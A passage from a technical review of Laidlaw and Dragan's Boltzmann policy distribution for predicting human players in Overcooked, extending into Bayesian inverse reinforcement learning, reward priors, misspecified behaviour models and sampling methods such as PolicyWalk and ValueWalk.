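Laidlaw and Dragan gave each model a recorded game up to a given moment and scored its prediction of the player's next action. The main benchmark is behaviour cloning, which trains a network on human actions recorded in the same kitchen but in different games from the test. The table also includes their other baselines and ablations, such as the reward-free model, a transformer trained on games played by thousands of random policies.

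| Model | Trained on human play | Uses the reward | Adapts during the game | Prediction of human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy from self-play | No | Yes | No | No better than random |
| Boltzmann rationality | No | Yes | No | No better than random |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | No | Best or close to best |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | Yes | No | No | Similar to or slightly worse than behaviour cloning |
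| Behaviour cloning during the game only | No | No | Yes | Generally worse than behaviour cloning |
| Random policies, transformer | No | No | Yes | Good overall, poor without "stay" |
| Boltzmann policy distribution, mean-field | No | Yes | Yes | Worse than the transformer |
| Boltzmann policy distribution, transformer | No | Yes | Yes | Close to behaviour cloning |

Without training on human play, the transformer predicted players nearly as well as behaviour cloning in all three kitchens. In one example from each kitchen, a player returned to the same state several times and repeated the same suboptimal action. The policy distribution came to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one. The model was designed to capture this pattern, but three chosen examples can't show how common it is.

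Comparing the transformer with behaviour cloning doesn't isolate the value of the Boltzmann policy distribution. Behaviour cloning predicts from the current state alone, so it learns what the recorded players did on average and can't adapt to the current player. The transformer isn't trained on the recorded players' games, but it adapts throughout the game. "Behaviour cloning during the game only" starts with random weights and updates them after every action, so it adapts without a useful prior. Its weaker results suggest that adaptation alone isn't enough. None of the baselines both trains on other people's games and adapts to the current player, and a model that did both might predict better than any of these.

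The behaviour-cloning network uses features that Carroll and colleagues designed by hand, whereas the transformer takes the kitchen as a grid. Behaviour cloning did slightly worse when Laidlaw and Dragan gave it the raw grid instead.

### The effect of "stay" actions

Because most of the recorded actions are "stay", a model can score well by always giving "stay" a high probability. A uniform guess over six actions has a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79 nats. If 60% of actions were "stay", a model that always gave "stay" a probability of 0.6 and the other five actions 0.08 each would lower this to 1.32 nats without using the state.

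Laidlaw and Dragan therefore repeated the evaluation without these steps and removed "stay" from each model's predictions. Boltzmann rationality then predicted people better, but behaviour cloning and the policy distribution remained ahead. Boltzmann rationality thus did poorly in the main comparison partly because it did not predict pauses, and not only because it cannot learn habits. Carroll and colleagues similarly observed that planning agents planned for a partner who moves optimally, whereas people play much more slowly.

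On the remaining actions, the transformer and behaviour cloning had similar cross-entropy, but the action that behaviour cloning rated most likely was correct slightly more often.

### The puzzle of the smaller latent vector

Laidlaw and Dragan also reduced the latent vector z from 1,000 entries to 100. This worsened the mean-field predictions and the performance of partners trained on the distribution, but not the transformer's predictions. They then searched directly for values of z that gave low cross-entropy on the human games, but even these didn't predict as well as the transformer.

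This is surprising if the transformer is computing the posterior predictive. Over a whole game, the total cross-entropy of exact Bayesian prediction is

−log ∫ p(z) ∏ₜ f(aₜ | sₜ, z) dz ≥ −log max_z ∏ₜ f(aₜ | sₜ, z),

because an average over z can't exceed the maximum. Exact inference therefore can't beat the best single latent vector chosen with hindsight. If the search found vectors close to the best ones, then the transformer predicted people better than exact inference in its own model would have.

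Laidlaw and Dragan are unsure why this happens, but suggest that the transformer may be good at predicting people unlike those in its training data. For instance, it may adjust when a person changes habits halfway through a game, which no single z allows. Or the search may have stopped at a poor local optimum, since a network's output can depend on z in complicated ways.

A third possible explanation is that the transformer also learns from the partner's moves. Both players share the same z while the policy network trains. If they also share it in the simulated games, the partner's moves carry information about z, which the transformer can pick up from the changing states. The inequality above covers only the player's own actions, so it wouldn't strictly apply. In the recorded games, however, the two players are different people, so a transformer that treats the partner's habits as evidence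 about the player would sometimes be misled.

Whichever explanation is right, good predictions from the transformer don't show that the policy network represents human policies well. Mean-field inference and partner training both use the policy network directly, and both did worse with a smaller latent vector.

### Playing with a simulated human partner

Prediction matters in Overcooked because a player who expects the wrong behaviour from their partner can badly hurt the team's score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a simple cooperative game in which an agent goes left because the best joint outcome there is worth 8. If the human then makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game. But in a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent.

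In Overcooked, agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with a "human proxy", a behaviour-cloning model trained on held-out human games. Agents trained with a separate behaviour-cloning model did much better with the proxy. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people, whom the behaviour-cloning model predicted much less well than it predicted the proxy. Even a fairly inaccurate model of people can apparently produce a better partner than assuming they are optimal.

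Laidlaw and Dragan used the same kind of proxy to test partners trained on the Boltzmann policy distribution. In each training game, the partner played with a newly sampled policy, and PPO treated that policy's actions as part of the environment. They compared these partners with ones trained on other human models, running 1,000 games with the proxy from each starting arrangement.

The partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens, and approached but didn't always match the partners trained on behaviour cloning. Forced Coordination was one kitchen where they had no advantage. Carroll and colleagues found that their behaviour-cloning models scored well below the average human in that kitchen, so the proxy is less reliable there.

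A partner with memory should recognise a player's habits and adjust to them. Training such a partner directly didn't work well, so Laidlaw and Dragan gave it the internal summary from the LSTM they had already trained to predict actions, and trained it for twice as many iterations. It still performed about the same as a partner without memory. They suggest this may be because such a partner is hard to train, rather than because there is nothing to adapt to.

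The proxy may also be part of the reason. It was trained on several people's games together and chooses actions from the current state alone. If half of those people always pass onions on the left and half always on the right, behaviour cloning learns to choose each side with equal probability every time, so watching the proxy for a minute doesn't help a partner predict its next pass. Memory could still help a partner learn how the proxy differs from the sampled policies, but averaging has removed most of the habits that distinguish one person from another. A test with real people would be much more informative about memory.

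### What the two methods cost

Mean-field inference needs no further training once the policy network is trained, but it is slow during the game. The first term of the ELBO includes every past action, so if each gradient step uses the full history, a game of 1,200 steps requires about 719,000 evaluations of the policy network for each draw of z. A timestep lasts about 0.15 seconds, so a robot keeping up with a person would need a fast implementation or have to drop older actions.

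The transformer moves almost all of this work to before the game. The training command in Laidlaw and Dragan's published code uses 5,000 batches of 16,000 timesteps, which matches four passes over 20 million simulated steps (50,000 games of 400 steps). At normal speed, these games would take about 35 days to play, in addition to the 87 days of play used to train the policy network. Behaviour cloning in Cramped Room needs about 14 recorded games, or 42 minutes of play by two people. The policy distribution needs less human data than behaviour cloning, but it requires a simulator, a known reward and much more computing.

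Both methods require a new policy network when the kitchen or the reward changes, and the transformer also requires new simulated games and another round of training. This extra work is worthwhile if the observer has to predict many people in the same environment, or has to predict quickly. With only a few test games in each kitchen, the transformer's faster predictions are convenient but don't make up for the extra training.

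The methods also differ in what an analyst can inspect. Mean-field inference produces a distribution over latent vectors, so the analyst can sample a z that fits the person and run its policy in states the person has never visited. In the gridworld, individual entries of z had a clear meaning. With 1,000 entries, a list of means and standard deviations is hard to interpret by itself, so the analyst would have to look at the resulting behaviour.

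The transformer has no z to inspect, but an analyst can still use it to simulate how a person might continue by sampling an action from its prediction, advancing the game and repeating. If its predictions were exact, this would have the same result as drawing one z from the posterior and following that policy. But errors can build up over a long simulation, and the sampled actions are not constrained to remain consistent with a single policy.

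### Players unlike the simulated ones

Amortised inference relies on training examples that resemble the people it will be applied to. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) shows that networks trained on data from scientific simulators to infer hidden quantities can produce overconfident posteriors. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence is more harmful than excess caution because it can lead a scientist to reject a correct hypothesis. An overconfident observer could similarly rule out a habit that the person has. The thesis introduces a diagnostic for overconfidence and two remedies. One remedy, balancing, adds a training penalty that favours calibrated or cautious posteriors. The other uses Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty about the network's weights and can work with fewer simulations.

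The Overcooked transformer is easier to check than most such networks because it predicts the next action, which the observer soon sees. About 80% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 80% should occur. Checking this on new simulated games would reveal insufficient training, and checking it on recorded human games would also reveal differences between people and the simulated players. A low average cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibration in rare situations.

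Laidlaw and Dragan had no exact posterior to compare with in Overcooked, but researchers can check an amortised posterior this way when the model is small enough. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) infer how many steps ahead a person plans and how much they can hold in working memory. The person clicks on a tree of options to reveal rewards and then chooses a path. Each quantity has only a few possible values, so exact Bayesian inference is feasible, and its results are used to train a network. When used to find the trees that reveal most about a person's planning, the network ranked the candidates much as exact inference did, with much less computation. However, the participants were simulated from the same model, so this result supports the approximation but not its use on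 people who plan differently.

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, study what happens when the data do come from outside the simulations. They warn that the network's output can then be arbitrarily wrong, and add a training loss that can use real data with unknown parameters. In the notation of the policy network, Bayes' rule gives

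log p(h) = log p(z) + log p(h | z) − log p(z | h).

The left side doesn't depend on z, so the right side must have the same value for every z. Replacing the exact posterior with the network's approximation q(z | h) breaks this equality wherever the approximation is wrong. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the right side across draws of z from q. (Its average over the same draws is the ELBO.)

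In a test with 20-dimensional normal data, Kucharský and colleagues trained on simulations centred on 0 and applied the self-consistency loss to 32 datasets centred on 5. The estimates of log p(h) became almost exact at 5 and stayed close to the true values at 8, farther out than any training data. These gains depended on an exact formula for the likelihood, and the results were inconsistent without one.

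Kucharský and colleagues also compared networks that estimate a posterior over parameters with networks that output the final quantity directly. The posterior networks were consistently better, and only the direct ones failed to recover from misspecified data. The Overcooked result is the reverse, since the transformer skips the posterior and predicts people better than mean-field inference. But Kucharský and colleagues have a different task, which is to compare statistical models, not predict actions. Their posterior networks are also much more flexible than a product of Gaussians, so the Overcooked result may reflect the limits of the Gaussians more than the value of representing z.

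An amortised posterior over z would be a natural middle option to try. A network could map the history to a flexible distribution over latent vectors, which the analyst could inspect without having to fit a new one at each step. The policy network already supplies the exact likelihood of a player's actions, so self-consistency training could use recorded human games without knowing anyone's z. But this training wouldn't by itself prevent mode collapse. If q matches one of two equal peaks exactly and ignores the other, the right side of the equation is the same for every draw from q, and the loss is zero. Only the simulated games, where z is known and comes from both peaks, would penalise q for missing one.

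## Inferring rewards through a distribution over policies

In the calculations so far, the observer knew the reward and used behaviour to learn about the policy. In IRL the observer doesn't know the reward either, and has to infer it by way of the policy:

p(R | D) ∝ p(R) ∫ p(D | π) p(π | R) dπ

Here p(R) is the prior over reward functions, and p(π | R) is the Boltzmann policy distribution for the reward R. The integral is the likelihood of R, which is the probability of the record averaged over all the policies that people with that reward might follow.

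Laidlaw and Dragan leave this use of their model to future work, and no one seems to have published a test of it. The closest work, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), cites Laidlaw and Dragan's paper but links policies to rewards differently.

### Four slow mornings as evidence about the reward

Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about the commuter who took route A on four mornings. Either route A is better by 2, or route B is better by 2 (after multiplying by β). Under Boltzmann rationality, she takes route A with probability 0.88 if A is better and 0.12 if B is better. The ratio of these probabilities is e², or about 7.4. The mornings are independent, so the ratio for all four is e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1 in favour of A being better.

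Under the policy distribution, let p again be the probability that she takes route A. If A is better by g, a policy has weight

w_g(p) = p^(−0.8) (1 − p)^(−0.8) exp(gp),

and k mornings on route A have likelihood

L_g(k) = ∫ pᵏ w_g(p) dp / ∫ w_g(p) dp.

For four mornings, this is 0.672 at g = 2 and 0.110 at g = −2, so the record favours "A is better" by only 6.1 to 1. Multiplying the successive predictions gives the same result. They are 0.20, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.91 if B is better, and 0.80, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96 if A is better. The first morning contributes a factor of 3.9 to the ratio, and the fourth only 1.06, because by then both hypotheses predict that she will repeat her earlier choice.

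| Mornings on route A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | 7.4 | 55 | 2,981 | 485 million | unbounded |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

(Entries are the odds in favour of "A is better by 2" over "B is better by 2", if the observer starts with even odds.)

The limit of 7.4 follows from the two integrals in L_g. Since w₂(p) = e^(4p) w₋₂(p), switching from g = −2 to g = 2 multiplies the numerator by the average of e^(4p) over the policies still plausible if B is better. That average is at most e⁴. Substituting 1 − p for p shows that the switch multiplies the denominator by exactly e². The likelihood ratio is therefore at most e⁴/e² = e², and it approaches this value as evidence for p = 1 accumulates. The bound holds for every α, but α affects how fast the ratio approaches it. At α = 1, the ratio is 3.8 after four mornings.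 As α approaches 0, the ratio after just one morning approaches 7.4.

Watching the commuter for longer can reveal her policy, but that policy is only one draw from the distribution that depends on the reward. If she is known to take route A with long-run probability p, the ratio is e^(4p − 2), which is 3.3 for p = 0.8. If four different commuters share a reward and each takes route A on the one morning we see them, the ratio is 3.9⁴, or about 242. If all four always take it, the ratio approaches 2,981 with longer observation. Under the policy distribution, evidence therefore accumulates as we observe more people, whereas Boltzmann rationality counts each morning as new evidence, even from the same person.

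This matters most when the observer has other reasons to think the commuter is making a mistake. Say a map shows that route B is shorter, so the observer gives "A is better" a prior probability of only 5%. After four slow mornings, that probability rises to 99.4% under Boltzmann rationality and to 24% under the policy distribution.

The evidence from one person can be much stronger than this if their policy would be very hard to follow by accident. For any two rewards with returns J₁ and J₂, the likelihood ratio is the posterior average of exp(β(J₁ − J₂)) divided by its prior average, with both averages taken under the second reward. It can't exceed exp(β × range), where the range is the difference between the largest and smallest values of J₁ − J₂ over all policies. The earlier task gives a reward of 1 only for making the right choice in all ten states. At β = 21, learning that someone follows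 the one successful policy favours that reward over a reward of zero everywhere by about 58 million to 1.

### The normaliser no longer cancels

When Laidlaw and Dragan trained their policy network, the normaliser dropped out because the reward was fixed. When the observer compares rewards, each has its own normaliser:

Z(R) = E_base[ exp(β J_R(π)) ],

where J_R(π) is the return under R and the average is over policies drawn from the base distribution. An observer who ignored Z(R) would infer rewards that are simply large. Adding a constant to the reward of both routes changes nothing about the commuter's preferences, but it multiplies the unnormalised weight of every policy. If route B's reward is fixed at zero, leaving out Z(R) turns the ratio of 6.1 into 45.

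Estimating Z(R) from random policies fails when few policies succeed. In the ten-state task at β = 21, Z is 22.8, and nearly all of it comes from one of the 60 million policies. A sample of a million random policies misses that policy 98% of the time, and the estimate is then 1.

The policy network's training objective gives another estimate of log Z(R), since the maximum of β E_q[J] − KL(q‖p_base) is a lower bound on it. But this estimate needs an accurate value for the KL divergence, which the discriminator doesn't provide. An error of 1.8 nats in the difference in log Z between two rewards is enough to cancel all the evidence from the commuter's four mornings.

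An analyst who only wants to find the most likely reward can avoid Z(R) by using the gradient of the log-likelihood:

∂ log p(D | R) / ∂R(s, a) = β ( posterior visits to (s, a) − prior visits to (s, a) )

"Visits" are the expected discounted number of times the person takes action a in state s, averaged over the posterior or the prior for the current R. For the commuter at g = −2, the posterior average for route A is 0.93 and the prior average is 0.20, so a gradient step raises the reward of route A. Each step changes R, so the next step needs new samples from both distributions.

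A network could map a state, a latent vector and a reward to action probabilities, f(s, z, R). For a given R, drawing z at random samples a policy from a normalised distribution, so the likelihood is an average over z and doesn't require Z(R). Training doesn't require Z(R) either, because log Z(R) is constant for each reward. The average over z is hard to compute for long records, but a transformer that also received R could provide the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive actions, as in the two-route calculation.

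The network would have to learn the policy distribution for every reward the observer might consider. Laidlaw and Dragan's network needed 50 million steps of Overcooked to learn it for one reward. At that rate, training separately for 100 rewards would take 5 billion steps. Similar rewards could share some of this training, but it isn't clear how much that would save. The approximation would also have to be about equally accurate for every reward. If the network represented habits well for one reward and poorly for another, the observer would favour the first for reasons unrelated to what the person wants.

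### Two priors from 2011

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, had already set out two ways of linking policies and rewards. They study several demonstrations at once, such as those from experts who do the same task but may have different rewards. A shared prior over the distribution of rewards and policies lets the observer learn about one expert from the others.

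One of their models gives each expert a softmax policy with an unknown inverse temperature c. The algorithm draws rewards and values of c from the prior, computes the policy for each pair, and weights the pair by the probability of the demonstration under that policy. For a given reward, the policy is uncertain only because c is. The model therefore can't represent a habit of taking the worse route, and neither can the softmax model with a separate β for each state. With an exponential prior of mean 1 on c, the commuter's four mornings favour "A is better by 2" by 43 to 1. This ratio is far below 2,981 to 1, but it still grows without limit as she repeats the trip.

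The other model puts a prior on policies without reference to reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prefer it because they find a parametric form such as softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify". It works in four steps:

1. Draw K policies from the posterior given the demonstration.
2. For each policy and each candidate reward, compute the loss, which is the largest amount in any state by which the policy's value falls short of the optimal value.
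3. For each tolerance ε, divide the probability among the rewards under which the policy's loss is below ε, in proportion to their prior weights.
4. Average the result over a prior on ε and over the K policies.

The prior on ε represents how close to optimal the observer expects people to be. Suppose it is exponential with rate 1, and the observer knows that the commuter always takes route A. Her loss is 0 if A is better and 2 if B is better. If ε is below 2, only "A is better" is consistent with her policy, and above that the two hypotheses share the probability equally. The probability that A is better is therefore 1 − e⁻²/2 ≈ 0.93, or odds of about 14 to 1. As with the policy distribution, watching her on more mornings can't raise this probability.

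When there are finitely many candidate rewards, all between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value function is at most (2 + ½√ln K) / ((1 − γ)√K), where K is the number of policies. With γ = 0.9 and K = 10,000, this bound is 0.35, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10.

The loss has a weakness that the Boltzmann policy distribution avoids. Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal and has a loss of 0, so no behaviour counts against that reward. If we add the hypothesis "the routes are equally good", it ties with "A is better" no matter how often the commuter takes route A. In the ten-state task, a reward of zero would tie with the true reward, whereas the policy distribution favours the true reward by 58 million to 1. The difference comes from dividing by Z(R), which gives each policy a low probability if most policies do equally well under R. The loss compares a policy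 only with the best one, so it doesn't account for how many others would have done as well.

### Inferring the policy before the reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis develop the second of these models for games with several agents. They also infer a posterior over policies before considering rewards, and then weight each reward by how well it explains those policies:

p(R | D) ∝ p(R) ∫∫ exp(−c G(R, β, π)) p(β) p(π | D) dβ dπ

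The gap G measures how far the policies are from optimal under R, and c (no longer an inverse temperature) sets how strictly the observer expects them to be close. They use a form of Langevin sampling, first for the policies and then for the rewards:

1. For each group of agents, start with a table of action scores that a softmax turns into policies.
2. Repeatedly change the scores to raise the policies' prior probability and the likelihood of the demonstrations, adding noise each time. Discard the early results and store the later policies.
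3. Start with random reward parameters.
4. At each step, draw one stored set of policies for each group and a value of β from its prior. Change the rewards to reduce the gap and raise their prior probability, again adding noise.
5. Keep the later rewards as samples from the posterior.

They try two gaps. The imitation gap is the most that any one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while the others keep theirs, so computing it requires solving a planning problem. The policy stability gap uses each agent's soft response, which is the softmax of its action values when everyone keeps their current policies. For each agent, the KL divergence between its policy and its soft response is summed over states, and the gap is the largest of these sums. This takes much less computation than the imitation gap because it only requires the values of the current policies.

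The stability gap has a simple interpretation in the two-route example. If softmax gives the routes probabilities σ_A and σ_B under some reward, then

exp(−c KL(π‖σ)) ∝ σ_A^(cp) σ_B^(c(1−p)).

This is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood of c mornings, with route A taken on a share p of them. If a commuter always takes route A, the ratio is e² at c = 1 and 2,981 at c = 4, whether the record covers ten mornings or a thousand. At c = 1, the ratio for a known policy is e^(4p − 2), the same as under the Boltzmann policy distribution. The method thus limits how much a habit can count as evidence, but it does not represent habits separately, and a large c brings back the overconfidence of Boltzmann rationality.

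This approach also has a normaliser, an integral over rewards whose value depends on the policy, but Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as constant. They argue that with enough data the sampled policies are nearly the same, so their normalisers are too, though they note that convergence is slow. They checked this with 200 sampled policies in games of several sizes, using as few as three trajectories of 100 steps, and found variations typically within 20%. However, they drew the rewards for this check from a narrow distribution around the true ones, so it gives little evidence about rewards that are far from the truth but still fit the policies.

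The policy prior also doesn't depend on the reward. It centres on equal probabilities for all actions, and the sampled policies reflect it in states that the record never reaches. The gap counts those states as much as any others, which should pull the inferred reward towards indifference there. The Boltzmann policy distribution would instead give more probability to policies that act reasonably in those states under each candidate reward.

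### Random games and antisocial chefs

Villin and Dimitrakakis want to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In a group of n agents, agent i has the reward

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' r),

where r_i is its intrinsic reward and λ_i its altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0 and a spiteful one has a negative λ. Behaviour in one group is ambiguous, since an agent that helps its partner may care about the partner or may simply like the task. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two groups can resolve this, if the two sets of partners make the agent's situation different enough. The altruism levels are then exactly identifiable, and the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant.

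The proof assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's policy equals its soft response. The demonstrations in the experiments also come from such equilibria, which favours another method by Villin and Dimitrakakis. That method computes the equilibrium for each candidate reward and uses it as the likelihood. They compare both of their methods with two earlier ones, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which learn rewards for several agents from a single group.

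The main test used ten random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group of three agents or divided among the four such groups that four agents can form.

| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error (× 10³) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first, stability gap | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 384 |
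| Policy first, imitation gap | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 | 684 |
| Equilibrium likelihood | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 | 6,200 |
| Policy first, stability gap | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 | 296 |
| Policy first, imitation gap | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 | 277 |
| Equilibrium likelihood | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 | 900 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 | 312 |
| MAAIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 | 2,917 |

(Errors are mean squared errors. An altruism error of 1 is what random guessing would give.)

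With four groups, inferring the policy first was the most accurate method and 16 times faster than computing equilibria. With one group, its altruism error was six times that of the equilibrium method. The equilibrium model was exactly right here, and assuming the right model of behaviour evidently helps a lot when the data are ambiguous. In smaller games with four players, five groups were enough to remove much of the ambiguity, but dividing the same data among more groups left fewer trajectories for each.

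With a nearly uniform reward prior, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Both methods also did worse when the demonstrations were very random or nearly deterministic.

The Overcooked test uses a small kitchen with 3,420 states and three simulated chefs, two of whom work at a time. One chef earns a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All are selfish or mildly spiteful, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 trajectories, Villin and Dimitrakakis built an AI partner whose altruism towards a chef could be set to any level, and compared it with a partner given the true rewards.

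| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error | Policy error | Error in the chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With data from all three pairs, the policy-first partner behaved almost like the one given the rewards, even at levels of altruism that no chef had shown. Raising the MAMQL partner's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes hurt. Most of this advantage comes from having data on the chefs in different pairs. With data from one pair, the policy-first method estimated altruism about as well as MAMQL, but its policy error was higher than MAMQL's or behaviour cloning's.

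The simulated chefs always play their equilibrium policies, so none of them has a bad habit. The experiments therefore don't test the method's main advantage for human data, that it needn't assume a particular form of rationality. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their gaps capture human irrationality.

### An even prior over rewards is uneven over policies

Every method in this section needs a prior over rewards, and an observer without relevant knowledge might reasonably choose a uniform one. A common choice in Bayesian IRL is to draw the reward for each state-action pair independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

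For example, suppose a traveller can take a taxi home, which ends the trip, or walk to a stop and choose between two trams. The taxi, the walk and each tram have their own reward, with no discounting. Taking the taxi is worth only its own reward, while walking is worth the walk's reward plus the better of the two tram rewards. The better of two uniform draws averages 1/3, compared with 0 for a single draw, so walking is optimal for 64% of reward functions. The observer therefore starts out expecting the traveller to walk, only because the stop offers more options. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that walk have a prior probability of 32% each, and the two that take the taxi have 18% each.

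Lazzati and Metelli remove the imbalance by making the prior uniform over a different set of rewards. A reward function can be written as

R(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V is the optimal value of a state and A(s, a), which is never positive, is how much worse action a is than the best one. They bound V and A instead of R, with a correction when the behavioural model is plain optimality. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for the same volume of rewards, and a similar result holds for Boltzmann rationality. The balance is specific to one environment and may not survive a change in the transitions.

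Their prior also gives a simple formula for the average reward that fits a person's behaviour. Under optimality, after rescaling, the average is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action in the states visited. The commuter who always takes route A therefore gets a reward of 1 for route A and 0 for route B. Under Boltzmann rationality, the average is the logarithm of π(a | s) divided by the probability of the person's most likely action. Both formulas assign higher rewards to the person's habitual actions. In a simulated grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions after the demonstration, and planning with the average reward still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same cells.

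A policy distribution doesn't solve this problem. With a small α and a large β, it puts nearly all its weight on optimal policies, so a uniform prior over rewards leads to the same preference for the tram stop. It does make the observer less inclined to equate habits with rewards, but the observer's conclusion then depends more on the prior. In the commuter example, the 5% prior from the map still strongly influenced the conclusion after four mornings and would still matter after a thousand.

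### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a behavioural model can be before it leads to the wrong reward. They treat a model as a function that assigns one policy to each reward. The true function generates the behaviour, and the observer infers the reward by inverting the assumed function. The assumed model is robust to the error if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the true reward. Two rewards may be equivalent because they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, because they rank all policies in the same order.

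The perfect-optimality model tolerates no error in either sense. Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies if the true behaviour gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest, which covers many kinds of random mistake. For the ranking of all policies, however, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. The entropy-regularised control model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on its randomness bonus.

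The commuter's habit falls outside these limits because her most likely action isn't the optimal one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality becomes certain that she prefers route A. An observer who uses the policy distribution never exceeds odds of 7.4 to 1, so other evidence can still correct the mistake. Records from several commuters who share a reward but have different habits can also correct it.

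These theorems don't cover policy distributions directly, because a policy distribution assigns many policies to each reward. In the ideal case, the observer knows the policies of infinitely many people who share a reward. Two rewards predict the same distribution over policies exactly when their values of βJ differ by the same amount for every policy. A wrong β therefore only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change how it ranks policies, as with Boltzmann rationality.

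A wrong base measure causes a larger error. Suppose a population of commuters with α = 0.2 is indifferent between the routes, but the observer's map lists the slow route twice. The observer expects indifferent people to take the slow route two thirds of the time and sees them take it half the time. The best fit is that the fast route is better by 1.1. Under Boltzmann rationality, the duplicated route causes the same kind of error, but the estimate is 0.7.

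Another problem arises when the observer uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Suppose a cyclist's shortcut has a gate that is open on half of all days, and she doesn't know in advance whether it will be open. One hypothesis gives her a reward of 2 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, and another does the reverse. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour under every model that depends only on expected return, including the policy distribution. If the gate in the new environment is open on 51% of days, the averages become 1.02 and 0.98. When the alternative route is worth 1, the shortcut is then the better choice under the first hypothesis and the worse choice under the second.

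The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. A reward of 100 for an open gate and −98 for a closed one also averages 1 at first, but its average rises to 2.98 after the change. This is why Skalse and Abate find that a small change in the transitions can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor. More data from the old environment wouldn't help, whether from one person or thousands.

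People may also discount differently from how these models assume. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who divides a reward t days away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising the next day costs 16, and the benefit the day after that is 30. The plan is at first worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she stays at home. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of agents like this generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

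Under the policy distribution, buying a membership and never using it can be a consistent mistake, but only a rare one. Without discounting, the full plan returns 13 and the unused membership returns −1. At β = 1, with equal base weight for each deterministic policy, fewer than one person in a million would buy a membership and never use it. If many gym members do this, the observer has to conclude that they like buying memberships.

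Each person's policy is an independent draw, so mistakes that many people share look like preferences. If four commuters always take route A because the same faulty map leaves out route B, the evidence that A is better approaches 2,981 to 1. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality reaches the same ratio after watching one commuter take route A on four mornings.

An observer could try to learn the base measure from the population as well, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared prior allows for an unknown distribution over policies. But a policy's weight is the base measure times exp(βJ), so a base measure that favours route A can produce exactly the same population as a reward that favours it. To distinguish the two, the observer would need to watch the same people in a situation where the reward is already known.

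## Variational reward posteriors checked against sampling

Researchers have tested variational inference of rewards under Boltzmann rationality, though apparently not yet with the Boltzmann policy distribution. In small problems, sampling can get close to the exact posterior, so they could measure how far each approximation was from it. All the methods in this section calculate the likelihood of a reward as the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed actions, using the optimal action values Q⋆.

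### Sampling rewards and sampling action values

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) represents a posterior with a long list of samples. The algorithm starts from a reward function, then repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it by comparing the posterior densities before and after. The normaliser p(D) cancels in this comparison, so the algorithm needs only the prior and the likelihood. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, even if it is skewed or correlated or has several peaks.

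Ramachandran and Amir introduced PolicyWalk, the original sampling method for rewards, in 2007. It moves to a neighbouring reward function on a grid of possible values, plans to find the optimal action values for that reward, and then computes the likelihood. Planning is the slowest step. In a large environment, it means training a reinforcement learning agent, which can take hours, and Chan and van der Schaar point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that sampling would repeat it thousands of times.

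Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by working backwards. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of action values and calculates the reward from the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

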